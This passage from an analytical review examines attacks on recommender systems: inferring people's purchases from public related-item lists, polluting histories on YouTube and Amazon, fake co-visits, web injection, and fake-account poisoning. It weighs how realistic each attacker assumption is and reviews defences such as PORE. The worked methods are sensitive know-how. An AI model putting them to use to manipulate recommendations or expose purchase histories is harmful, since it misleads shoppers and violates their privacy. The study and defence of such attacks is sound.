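| Steam reviews | 7.8 million reviews from about 2.6 million people | Ends in January 2018 | Yes |
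| MIND | News clicks from 1 million people | From 2019 | Yes |
| Yambda | 4.8 billion interactions from 1 million people | Released in 2025 | No |

Mao and colleagues credit Amazon and Steam with releasing this data, but researchers collected it. The difference matters because a company can withdraw data it publishes itself. Amazon once published a large set of reviews and later took it down, but it can't withdraw the copies that university researchers have made of its public pages.

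A larger dataset does not necessarily have more complete customer histories. The Netflix set has about 210 ratings per customer, while the much larger Amazon set has only about ten reviews per customer. The Netflix data is therefore better for copying whole histories, despite its age.

The age of the data matters more for some products than for others. Amazon reviews up to 2023 could still help a publisher find an established novel whose fans might like a new one. News clicks from 2019 are nearly useless for finding a similar older article, because hardly anyone now reads the articles from that time.

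Some attacks need item names. The Yambda dataset replaces track names with numbers, so someone who copied a listener's history would not know which songs to play on another service. CopyAttack couldn't use Yambda without another way to match the tracks, but PC-Attack could, because it ignores what the items are.

Keeping item names can also expose the people in a dataset. Netflix removed its customers' names but left the film titles and rating dates. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a customer's ratings and their approximate dates could usually find that customer's whole record. In 2010, Netflix cancelled plans for a second competition after a privacy lawsuit.

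### Inferring purchases from public lists

Narayanan and Shmatikov needed a released dataset to find a person's record. Calandrino and colleagues studied what an outsider could learn when the platform releases only lists of related items, not users' histories. Their attacker already knows some items a person has and watches how the lists for those items change.

Suppose the attacker knows that Anna owns five obscure books. On Tuesday, a guide to bankruptcy enters the related lists of all five. Few other people own the same five books, so Anna has probably just added the guide to her collection. In its simplest form, the method gives each possible item t a score:

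score of t = number of Anna's known items whose related lists t has entered or climbed

If the score passes a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that Anna has added t. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable conclusions. Obscure items provide better evidence because one purchase can change their lists, while lists for best-sellers mostly reflect what thousands of other people do.

Calandrino and colleagues tested this on LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books. They followed three very active members for four months and assumed the attacker knew 200 books in each collection. Depending on the threshold, the method produced either 58 conclusions per person, of which half were correct, or six, of which 90% were correct. Some mistakes came from public libraries with accounts on the site. If a library owned all the same books as a member, a book it added could look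 like the member's addition.

The results on Last.fm were weaker. For one listener, 557 of the method's 2,612 guesses were correct. With a much higher threshold, it found seven tracks with 70% accuracy. The researchers knew each listener's 500 most-played tracks in advance. The site updated its lists only once during the six-month test, and that single update mixed the effects of one person's listening with those of millions of others.

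On Amazon, Calandrino and colleagues followed the active reviewers among the 999 for a month. The method made 290,182 guesses about purchases, of which only 787 had support from at least five known items. Amazon keeps purchase histories private, so they couldn't measure how often the guesses were right, but they describe three that the customers later confirmed by reviewing the products. These cases show that the method can work on a very large shop.

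In a simulation with Netflix data, Calandrino and colleagues sampled 10,000 users and assumed that half of each person's history was public. About 1,570 users had at least 100 public ratings, making them suitable targets. In one month, the method could identify 4.5% of these users' new ratings at 90% accuracy, or roughly 68 out of 1,510. The sample was small because inference would have been much harder with all Netflix users, so a large platform probably leaks less about each person.

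They also describe a method that uses fake accounts, for recommenders based on the k most similar users. The attacker gives each of k fake accounts the same eight or so items that Anna is known to have. Each fake account's closest matches should then be the other fakes and Anna, so any new item recommended to it probably comes from her history. This method assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, and the researchers did not try it on a live site.

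These experiments show that a platform that hides users' histories can still reveal parts of them. The technique is less useful for promoting a product, because the attacker must already know a good part of a person's history and may wait months to learn a few more items. Reading the related lists directly is a much easier way to find out which items go together.

Some services at the time made it very easy for an attacker to calculate item similarity without seeing any user's history. LibraryThing, for example, published the exact number of members who had both of two related books. The cosine formula for item similarity requires only this number and the number of members who have each book.

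The tests also give rare evidence of how quickly live recommendations change. LibraryThing updated its lists daily, and Amazon's could change from one day to the next. Last.fm normally took about a month to update, and Hunch, a recommendation site that published statistics on its users' answers, took two to three weeks. An attack that learns from ten rounds of feedback could finish in days on the first two sites but would take most of a year on Last.fm.

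### Polluting a real person's history

The first large experiments on live services added activity to real people's histories rather than using fake profiles. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) tested this attack on YouTube, Google and Amazon. When a person visits a web page the attacker controls, the page makes their browser send requests to one of these services in the background. The service records the requests as the person's own views or searches, and changes what it shows them.

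For YouTube, the attacker had to know that watching one video makes the service recommend certain others. YouTube's engineers had already described their recommendation method in a paper. To find suitable videos, the researchers watched candidates from a new account and checked which recommendations followed. They needed no other user's history and no information about the person they were attacking.

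In one attack on YouTube, researchers tried to promote 25 videos from each of 100 popular channels to new accounts. YouTube's suggestion list usually had two places for personal recommendations at that time, and the promoted videos filled both every time. But this was the easiest case, because a new account has no viewing history to compete with the attack.

The attack also promoted a new video with hardly any views. The researchers uploaded two videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other, and the resulting 65 and 68 views were enough to link them. When the attack added the first video to a new account's history, YouTube recommended the second, and put it at the top of the suggestions in 80 of 114 tests. An attacker with a new item could therefore create the link to item A instead of finding an existing one.

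The attack had a smaller but still substantial effect on real accounts. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of the three videos they watched next. The promoted channel had only about 3,500 subscribers. Among the ten volunteers who shared their histories, the attack usually worked less well on those who had watched more videos. The volunteers watched their three videos immediately after the attack, so the test doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

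On Amazon, Xing and colleagues tried to promote the 100 best-selling products in each of 32 categories and succeeded about 78% of the time. One version of the attack added a related product to the customer's recently viewed items, and the other added a search for the target product. The second version's success is not very surprising, because Amazon filled one recommendation list with the top results for the customer's latest search. A search for a particular juicer therefore led to recommendations for that juicer.

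The attack worked less well on ordinary products. Among 3,000 products chosen at random, those in the top 2,000 of their category had at least a 50% chance of promotion through a viewed item. Less popular products had a lower chance, as in several of the simulations, probably because few customers had bought them together with anything else.

The test on Google targeted personalised search rather than recommendations in the usual sense. Adding a few searches to a person's history improved the position of 44% of the target pages that were already among the first ten results. The effect lasted at most ten minutes or four further searches. A version meant to last longer improved the position of only 17% of such pages.

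Browsers have since made the method harder to use. In 2020, Chrome began withholding a site's login cookies from most requests that come from other sites, unless the site allows them. Xing and colleagues had already called their attack fragile, and suggested that YouTube could check whether enough time had passed for someone to watch the whole video. YouTube's recommender has also changed. In 2016, its engineers described a system that uses deep neural networks. The 2013 success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the same attack would work now.

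### Fake visits to pairs of items

Yang and colleagues tested a different attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. Their attacker repeatedly visits the target item and a chosen anchor item in the same browser session. If the service recommends items that people often visit together, the target can appear in the anchor's recommendation list for everyone, not only for one person whose history the attacker has changed.

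Yang and colleagues describe three levels of attacker knowledge in their slides. An insider knows how many people visited each pair of items and how popular an item must be before the service recommends it. An outsider on YouTube can see the recommendations and each video's view count. An outsider on Amazon or eBay can see the recommendations but not how many visits each item received.

View counts matter because of how the service may measure similarity. In the version that Yang and colleagues give for YouTube,

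similarity of X and Y = visits to both / (visits to X × visits to Y)

Suppose items A and B have 10,000 visits each, and 1,000 people visited both. The similarity of A and B is 1,000/(10,000 × 10,000) = 0.00001. If a new item T has only ten visits, all from people who also visited A, the similarity of A and T is about 0.0001, ten times as high. With this formula, ten fake visits would be enough to rank T above B in similarity to A.

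A popularity threshold makes it harder for such an attack to succeed. If an item needs 500 visits before the service will recommend it, the attacker has to supply most of them, so the threshold largely determines how much effort the attack takes. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold may stop too early or make more visits than needed.

Outsiders can estimate the missing numbers. Yang and colleagues add a fake item and link it to an existing one through repeated visits until it appears in the recommendations. The number of visits this takes helps them estimate how strong the existing links are. On Amazon and eBay, the attacker must first estimate each item's popularity from public information. The attacker doesn't need any user's history but must be able to add an item to the site, as sellers and video-makers can.

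In the live tests, the researchers added fake visits, waited 48 to 72 hours, checked the recommendations and repeated this for about 21 days. They report that the attack worked on real services. These tests are better evidence of a practical threat than a simulation in which recommendations change immediately. At two to three days a round, though, 100 rounds of trial and error would take seven to ten months.

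Yang and colleagues propose that services show less exact popularity figures. A video with 3,827 views might display "3500+" or "2000+". From "2000+", an attacker would know only that the true number was between 2,000 and 3,999, and could misestimate it by a factor of almost two. Some services now show rounded figures, perhaps for other reasons. YouTube has rounded public subscriber numbers since 2019, and Amazon shows how many of a product customers bought in the past month as a rounded figure such as "1K+".

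The other suggested defences are to detect fake visits, ask suspicious visitors to prove they are human, and count only visits by registered users. The last would force the attacker to open accounts, but the service would lose information about genuine customers who browse without signing in.

### Visits from other people's browsers

*Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) studied a way to get visits from real people without asking them. For example, an attacker who controls a public Wi-Fi network can alter an unencrypted web page as it passes through, so that the visitor's browser also opens items on YouTube or another service. This could change one person's history or, if done to many people, create fake links between items.

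Before testing the attack, the researchers collected public data from YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the Chinese app store 360. They trained programs to predict whether one item would appear in another's recommendations, using information such as titles, comments, popularity and the number of recommendations the two items shared. The number of shared recommendations was the most useful information on all four services. Most of the predictions were very accurate, but the programs only had to tell real recommendations from random pairs, in data split evenly between the two. That is much easier than finding the best anchor among thousands of plausible items.

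The researchers then tried to promote items on live services and described the attack as feasible and "sometimes effective". For ethical reasons, they tested changes to personal histories only on a few accounts of their own. The wider attack would require control of a network that many people use, which an ordinary seller doesn't have. It also depends on unencrypted pages, which have become much rarer.

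### Documented fraud

In December 2002, Amazon's page for a book by the evangelist Pat Robertson recommended a sex guide for gay men. Amazon investigated, found that the link did not reflect the behaviour of ordinary shoppers, and removed it. Whoever was responsible only had to choose two books and visit their pages repeatedly. Yang and colleagues tested a mathematical version of the same basic method 15 years later.

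Most documented fraud concerns ratings and reviews. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent shopping site, accusing a weight-loss supplement seller of paying a website to post favourable reviews on Amazon. In 2022, Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups, alleging that the groups recruited people to write misleading reviews in return for money or free products. Neither scheme required information about what other customers had bought.

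Sellers have also found a simpler way to promote a new product. In 2023, the FTC accused the vitamin company Bountiful of presenting new products on Amazon as versions of established ones, so that they displayed the older products' ratings, reviews and best-seller badges. CopyAttack can't promote an item without previous users, but a seller who controls several product pages may be able to get around this by listing the new item as a version of one that already has them.

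Fake views and streams are cheap as well. Xing and colleagues found sellers offering 40,000 YouTube views for $15 and 10,000 subscribers for $30. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a musician with using thousands of automated accounts to play AI-generated songs and collect more than $10 million in royalties. They said he spread the plays over a huge number of songs so that none would attract attention, which didn't require knowing what real listeners play.

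Mao and colleagues point out that many websites limit how many accounts a person can register from one device or internet address. Paying real people instead of opening fake accounts also avoids this limit, because they already have accounts. Their purchase histories are real, so the fraudster gets realistic filler items without copying a history or training a model, although the items may have little to do with the product's likely buyers.

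The known cases suggest that fraudsters can often make money without the knowledge that academic attacks assume. They don't rule out that some fraudsters use it, because those attacks can be harder to notice. Anyone can read a suspicious review, but a customer or regulator would see much less evidence of a few dozen accounts buying well-chosen pairs of products.

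## The argument that the assumptions are impractical, premise by premise

The known cases of fraud needed little information about other customers, while most of the published black-box attacks need a good deal more. Zhang and Chen argue that this makes the published attacks impractical. Their reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. Most black-box attacks need external knowledge, and nothing guarantees that an attacker can get it.
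2. Most platforms hide users' histories or let users hide them.
3. Crawling a site for data is very slow, and the data may be poor.
4. Many of the attacks also need the target to retrain, which an attacker can't make it do.
5. Model extraction needs neither external knowledge nor retraining, so it is more practical.

In this argument, PC-Attack depends on external knowledge, PoisonRec on retraining, and CopyAttack, KGAttack and Leg-UP on both. The claims are partly true, but most apply to only some of these attacks.

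### Hidden histories

Privacy settings matter most to an attacker who wants the target platform's own user histories. In the Leg-UP experiments, the attack started with the full table of these histories, which no outsider could collect from YouTube or TikTok. Zhang and Chen's argument holds for attacks like this.

Critics of these assumptions have a weaker case when they treat the option to hide one's history as if everyone used it. Many people never change their settings. If half the members of a book site make their lists private, an attacker can still read the other half. In experiments, attacks that used a random half of the data kept most of their advantage. The visible members wouldn't be a random half, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse.

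An attacker who copies histories from another platform can ignore the target platform's privacy settings. Hiding data would stop CopyAttack only if every service that has the target item and enough of the same catalogue hid its users' histories, and nobody had kept an old copy. It is too late to do this for a well-known film from the 1990s, because the Netflix and MovieLens ratings are already public, but there is probably nothing to copy for a video posted on TikTok this morning. Zhang and Chen's example is an attack on Amazon that uses histories from eBay, which suits their case because ordinary sellers can't see those histories. However, the original tests of CopyAttack used published film ratings.

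Hiding user histories doesn't affect access to item metadata. Zhang and Chen list metadata among the knowledge that attackers often can't get, but all their examples of missing data concern users. Privacy settings aren't a problem for KGAttack, though it has others, such as knowledge graphs that leave out most of a catalogue.

Zhang and Chen also object that good external knowledge isn't "always available". This would matter to someone who wanted one method for every platform, but a publisher promoting one novel only needs to know what the readers of similar novels like.

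### Slow crawling

Crawling time depends on the platform's size and on what the attacker is collecting. If each user's history fits on one public page and the attacker keeps to four requests a minute, the limit that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues set themselves, collecting 10% of the histories would take 17 days on a site with a million users and almost five years on one with 100 million. PC-Attack's requirement of up to 10% of the target's data is therefore reasonable on a small, open site but impractical on a very large one.

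Some evidence supports the doubts about quality. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn by crawling and found that the information was usually too incomplete for the standard attacks to succeed.

But Zhang and Chen don't object to all crawling. They count Reverse Attack, which depends on crawled recommendation lists, as a kind of model extraction, the approach they consider practical. The difference is that an attacker learns more from a list of related products, which may summarise the behaviour of thousands of customers, than from a reviewer's profile, which describes one person's taste.

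### The dispute over retraining

Zhang and Chen call retraining the target "simply impossible for the attacker". Outsiders can't order a platform to retrain, but CopyAttack and KGAttack don't need it to. Fan and colleagues ran CopyAttack's main experiments on a frozen model. Chen and colleagues tested KGAttack on a frozen PinSage model and on NeuMF and KGCN models retrained on the fake profiles. Both attacks learn from the recommendations shown to the probe accounts, so they can work on any recommender that responds to new accounts, with or without retraining.

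A better objection is that the attacker has to wait. A fake account can't affect the recommendations of even a frozen graph-based model until the platform adds that account to its graph, and the attacker doesn't control when this happens. KGAttack checks its probe accounts 25 times in a run, which would take 25 days on a site that updates its recommendations daily and just over two years on one that updates them monthly, as Last.fm once did. Any practice runs would take additional time.

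Other attacks, including Leg-UP, PC-Attack and the trigger-item attack, need the platform to retrain its recommender only once. The attacker prepares all the fake profiles in advance, injects them and waits. Platforms have to retrain anyway so that their recommenders can learn about new products. The attacker doesn't need to know when this will happen, as long as the fake accounts aren't removed first.

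Zhang and Chen apply this objection unevenly. They count retraining against Leg-UP but not against PC-Attack, although a recommender such as NCF has to train on PC-Attack's profiles before they can affect anyone else's list. They don't count it against extraction either, although extraction only helps plan an attack and one use they suggest for the surrogate is data poisoning. Yue and colleagues had to retrain the target to test the fake profiles they planned with an extracted surrogate. Their other attack avoids retraining but needs access to a real person's history.

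### What extraction needs

Zhang and Chen say extraction works "without any prior knowledge". It has the advantage of not needing other people's histories, but the attacker still needs the item catalogue and a recommender that will respond to thousands of made-up histories. In Zhang and Chen's tests, the attacker could submit 3,000 histories and receive 100 ranked items per query, far more than most sites show.

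They argue that a platform would struggle to detect these queries because real people behave irregularly, which makes an abnormal history hard to define, and because an attacker can change the pattern if the platform starts to block it. This is plausible for a single history but less convincing for 3,000 new accounts, because the platform can also check when the accounts appeared, which devices they share and whether they ever buy anything.

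Gu and colleagues say that attackers can rarely get regular feedback from a recommender. They make this argument against attacks based on reinforcement learning, but extraction needs far more recommendation lists than those attacks do. "Rarely" seems too strong, since anyone with an account can read its recommendations. It is harder to read enough of them and, for CopyAttack and KGAttack, to see the effect of each batch of profiles before choosing the next. Extraction doesn't require seeing those effects, which is the best reason to consider it more practical.

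An attacker can also build a surrogate without any queries. Mao and colleagues trained a simple matrix-factorization model on half of a dataset's users and used it to plan attacks on two neural recommenders. With ten fake accounts on the Amazon book data, the promoted book's HR@20 rose from 0 to 0.76% on both, compared with 1.14% when the attacked recommender was the same type of model as the surrogate. So an attacker can build a surrogate from either queries or a suitable dataset, and for books the dataset is much easier to get.

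### What other researchers call unrealistic

Zhang and Chen's complaint is common. Researchers who propose a new attack often call the assumptions behind earlier attacks unrealistic and then make a different assumption of their own.

| Source | What it calls unrealistic or difficult | What its own attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Complete access to the model and its data | Another platform's histories, probe accounts |
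| Chen and colleagues | Getting another platform's histories | Item metadata, probe accounts |
| Mao and colleagues | Controlling over 1% of a large platform's accounts | Part of the target's interaction table |
| Gu and colleagues | Getting real users' interactions or regular feedback | Product titles, a language model |
| *Spattack* | Getting all or much of the interaction table | The model's parameters |
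| Zhang and Chen | Getting most external knowledge, making the target retrain | Lists for thousands of made-up histories |

Researchers proposing a new attack have a reason to find fault with earlier ones. Their criticisms may still be right, but few come with much evidence. Chen and colleagues reject CopyAttack's approach, saying that attackers lack cross-platform data "in the real world", but don't discuss the public datasets that CopyAttack used. Mao and colleagues call partial data a practical assumption, citing public datasets. Their view is reasonable for films, books and games, but rival shops keep their purchase data private, so Chen and colleagues' doubts are reasonable for shops.

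Chen and colleagues also assume that their probe accounts can belong to normal users who joined before the attack. This is doubtful because an outsider can't see a stranger's recommendations. In practice, the attacker would have to register these accounts or pay their owners.

*Spattack* has the strongest grounds for its complaint because it studies federated recommenders, which leave each user's history on the user's own device. The server sends out the current model, each participating device trains it on the local history, and the server combines the changes the devices send back, so there is no central table of histories for anyone to copy. The paper's point that interaction data is often sparse is weaker, because an attacker can read a sparse table as easily as a full one.

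The federated design hides the histories, but every participating device, including the attacker's, receives the numbers the model uses to represent each item. The attacker can also send back any changes to the model without inventing a believable history. In *Spattack*, the attacker picks items that suggest a particular audience, such as medications and canes for older people. The attack then simulates users who like these items and users who don't, and adjusts the target item's numbers to appeal only to the first group.

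On MovieLens 100K, about two malicious accounts (equal to 0.2% of users) put the target item in the top five for the whole intended audience and for 6.3% of everyone else. That audience seems to have been only seven people, since most of the percentages reported for it are multiples of one-seventh. The 6.3% would be about 59 people, so most of the people reached were outside the intended audience. The server could stop the attack on this dataset by taking the median of the suggested changes, but according to *Spattack*, this harms the recommendations too much for real use.

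### Planning for a well-informed attacker

A platform can't know in advance who will attack it or what they will have found out. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) therefore assumes that the attacker knows all the data and the model's structure and parameters, while the defender doesn't know the method of attack or which items the attacker wants to promote. Zhang and Chen criticise unrealistic assumptions, but they also allow for an attacker who has discovered the target's architecture, by training their defence against a student model of the same type as the target.

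Some attackers do have inside help. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six people over a scheme to bribe Amazon employees and contractors on behalf of outside sellers. According to the indictment, the insiders passed on confidential information, including details of the algorithms behind Amazon's product search. An employee with access to sales records could similarly tell a seller which products people buy together. Customers' privacy settings wouldn't prevent this, and they wouldn't help if the whole database leaked.

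The objection to worst-case tests is that they can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. A shop that took the results literally might give all its customers worse recommendations, or make it harder to open an account, to stop an attack that no outsider could carry out.

Tests that assume full knowledge exaggerate the threat from outsiders by varying amounts. On matrix-factorization recommenders, the attacker with full knowledge often did only modestly better than Reverse Attack, which relies mainly on lists that outsiders can read, so the worst case was a reasonable estimate of what a skilled outsider could do.

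A worst-case test can also understate the danger, because it measures only one way of using the information. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, RevAdv had the full table and still usually did worse than random profiles. A defence that stops a well-informed attacker might therefore fail against a less informed one with a better method. To rule this out, researchers need a guarantee that covers every possible set of fake profiles.

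### A guarantee that doesn't depend on knowledge

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee of this kind. It holds even if the attacker knows every rating, the algorithm and its parameters, and has each fake account rate every item in the catalogue. The only limit is on the number of fake accounts.

PORE can use almost any existing recommendation algorithm. It picks a small group of users at random, trains a recommender on their histories alone, and uses it to recommend one item to each of them. It does this 100,000 times with different random groups. Each recommendation counts as a vote, and each user's list is the ten items with the most votes for that user. The attack can't affect a model trained on a group with no fake accounts, and when fake accounts are rare, many groups have none.

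For each user, PORE calculates a number r such that

items from a chosen set that stay on the user's list ≥ r, for every attack with at most e fake accounts

The chosen set can be the list the user would have received without an attack, or the items the user is known to like. With the second choice, the guarantee sets a minimum for the recommendations' quality. If r = 3, for example, the user likes at least three of the ten recommendations, whatever the fake accounts do. PORE estimates the vote shares from a sample of all possible groups, so the calculation could be wrong, but the chance of an error for even one user is at most 0.1%.

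The voting reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, when there is no attack. On MovieLens-1M, the share of recommended films that matched users' held-out ratings fell from 27.0% to 26.3% for an item-based recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% for BPR, a matrix-factorization method. On MovieLens-100K, the changes were under half a percentage point.

Jia and colleagues show the guaranteed values only in charts, but the group sizes limit how high those values can be. By default, each group has 200 of the 943 users in MovieLens 100K and 500 of the 6,040 in MovieLens 1M. The table gives the share of an average user's models that would be trained without any fake accounts.

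| Fake accounts | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 92% |
| 5 | 31% | 65% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 42% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 9.0% |

The best case for the defender is that all the unaffected models vote for the same film. To push that film out of the top ten, the attacker has to get ten other films ahead of it, so the affected models must split their votes ten ways. They have enough votes once they outnumber the unaffected models by ten to one, which is when the unaffected share in the table falls to one in eleven, or 9.1%. Beyond that point, PORE can't guarantee even one item. MovieLens 100K reaches that point with 11 fake accounts and MovieLens-1M with 28, equal to 1.2% and 0.5% of the real users. The guarantee will usually fail sooner, because the unaffected models won't all agree.

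Smaller groups would let the guarantee hold against more fake accounts. But to withstand fake accounts equal to 1% of users, each model could learn from only about 240 people, however large the platform. Each model recommends items only to people in its own group, so on a platform with a million users, 100,000 such models would give the average person just 24 votes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and they measured the accuracy above with larger groups of 300 and 1,000 users. With those groups, the guarantee could cover at most six fake accounts on MovieLens 100K and 13 on MovieLens-1M.

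These limits result partly from assuming a very powerful attacker. A fake account that rates all 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K would be easy to spot, and Jia and colleagues expect a stronger guarantee if each account can rate only a limited number of items. The calculation also requires a table without fake accounts, which a platform already under attack may not have.

A more basic limitation is that the guarantee covers attacks meant to make recommendations worse in general, while most of the attacks that Zhang and Chen criticise promote a particular item. A seller needs only one place on each list, so even if PORE guaranteed nine of every user's ten recommendations, the seller's item could take the tenth place on every list. Jia and colleagues leave for future work a guarantee that would limit how many real users see the target item.

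Still, a guarantee like this would make the dispute over attackers' knowledge matter much less. The platform would have to estimate how many fake accounts an attacker could keep open, which it can judge far better than what the attacker has read, downloaded or bought from an employee.

### A verdict on each assumption

It is reasonable to assume that attackers have item metadata. Zhang and Chen give no good reason to doubt it, and the facts about films, books, music and branded products are public. The assumption is weak only where descriptions are missing or uninformative, as with many home videos.

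It is realistic to assume that an attacker can get histories from another platform for established films, books and games, but not for new items or most of what shops sell. Chen and colleagues therefore dismiss the assumption too broadly, though it would also be wrong to claim that any seller could use CopyAttack.

An attacker can realistically get some of the target's own user histories on sites where members share their lists or researchers have published a large sample, but not on services that show almost nothing about their users. Almost no outsider can get the full interaction table, so attacks that use it are best read as tests of what an insider or a thief could do.

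It is safe to assume that a platform will retrain its model once, because platforms update their models anyway. It is much harder to justify assuming that the attacker gets quick feedback after every few fake profiles. Needing that feedback is a bigger obstacle to KGAttack than needing metadata, and for well-known films it may be a bigger obstacle to CopyAttack than needing user histories.

Model extraction is practical as Reverse Attack does it, on sites that show related items to any visitor. Zhang and Chen tested a version that uses thousands of made-up histories and gets 100 recommendations at a time, which is no more realistic than several of the assumptions they reject.
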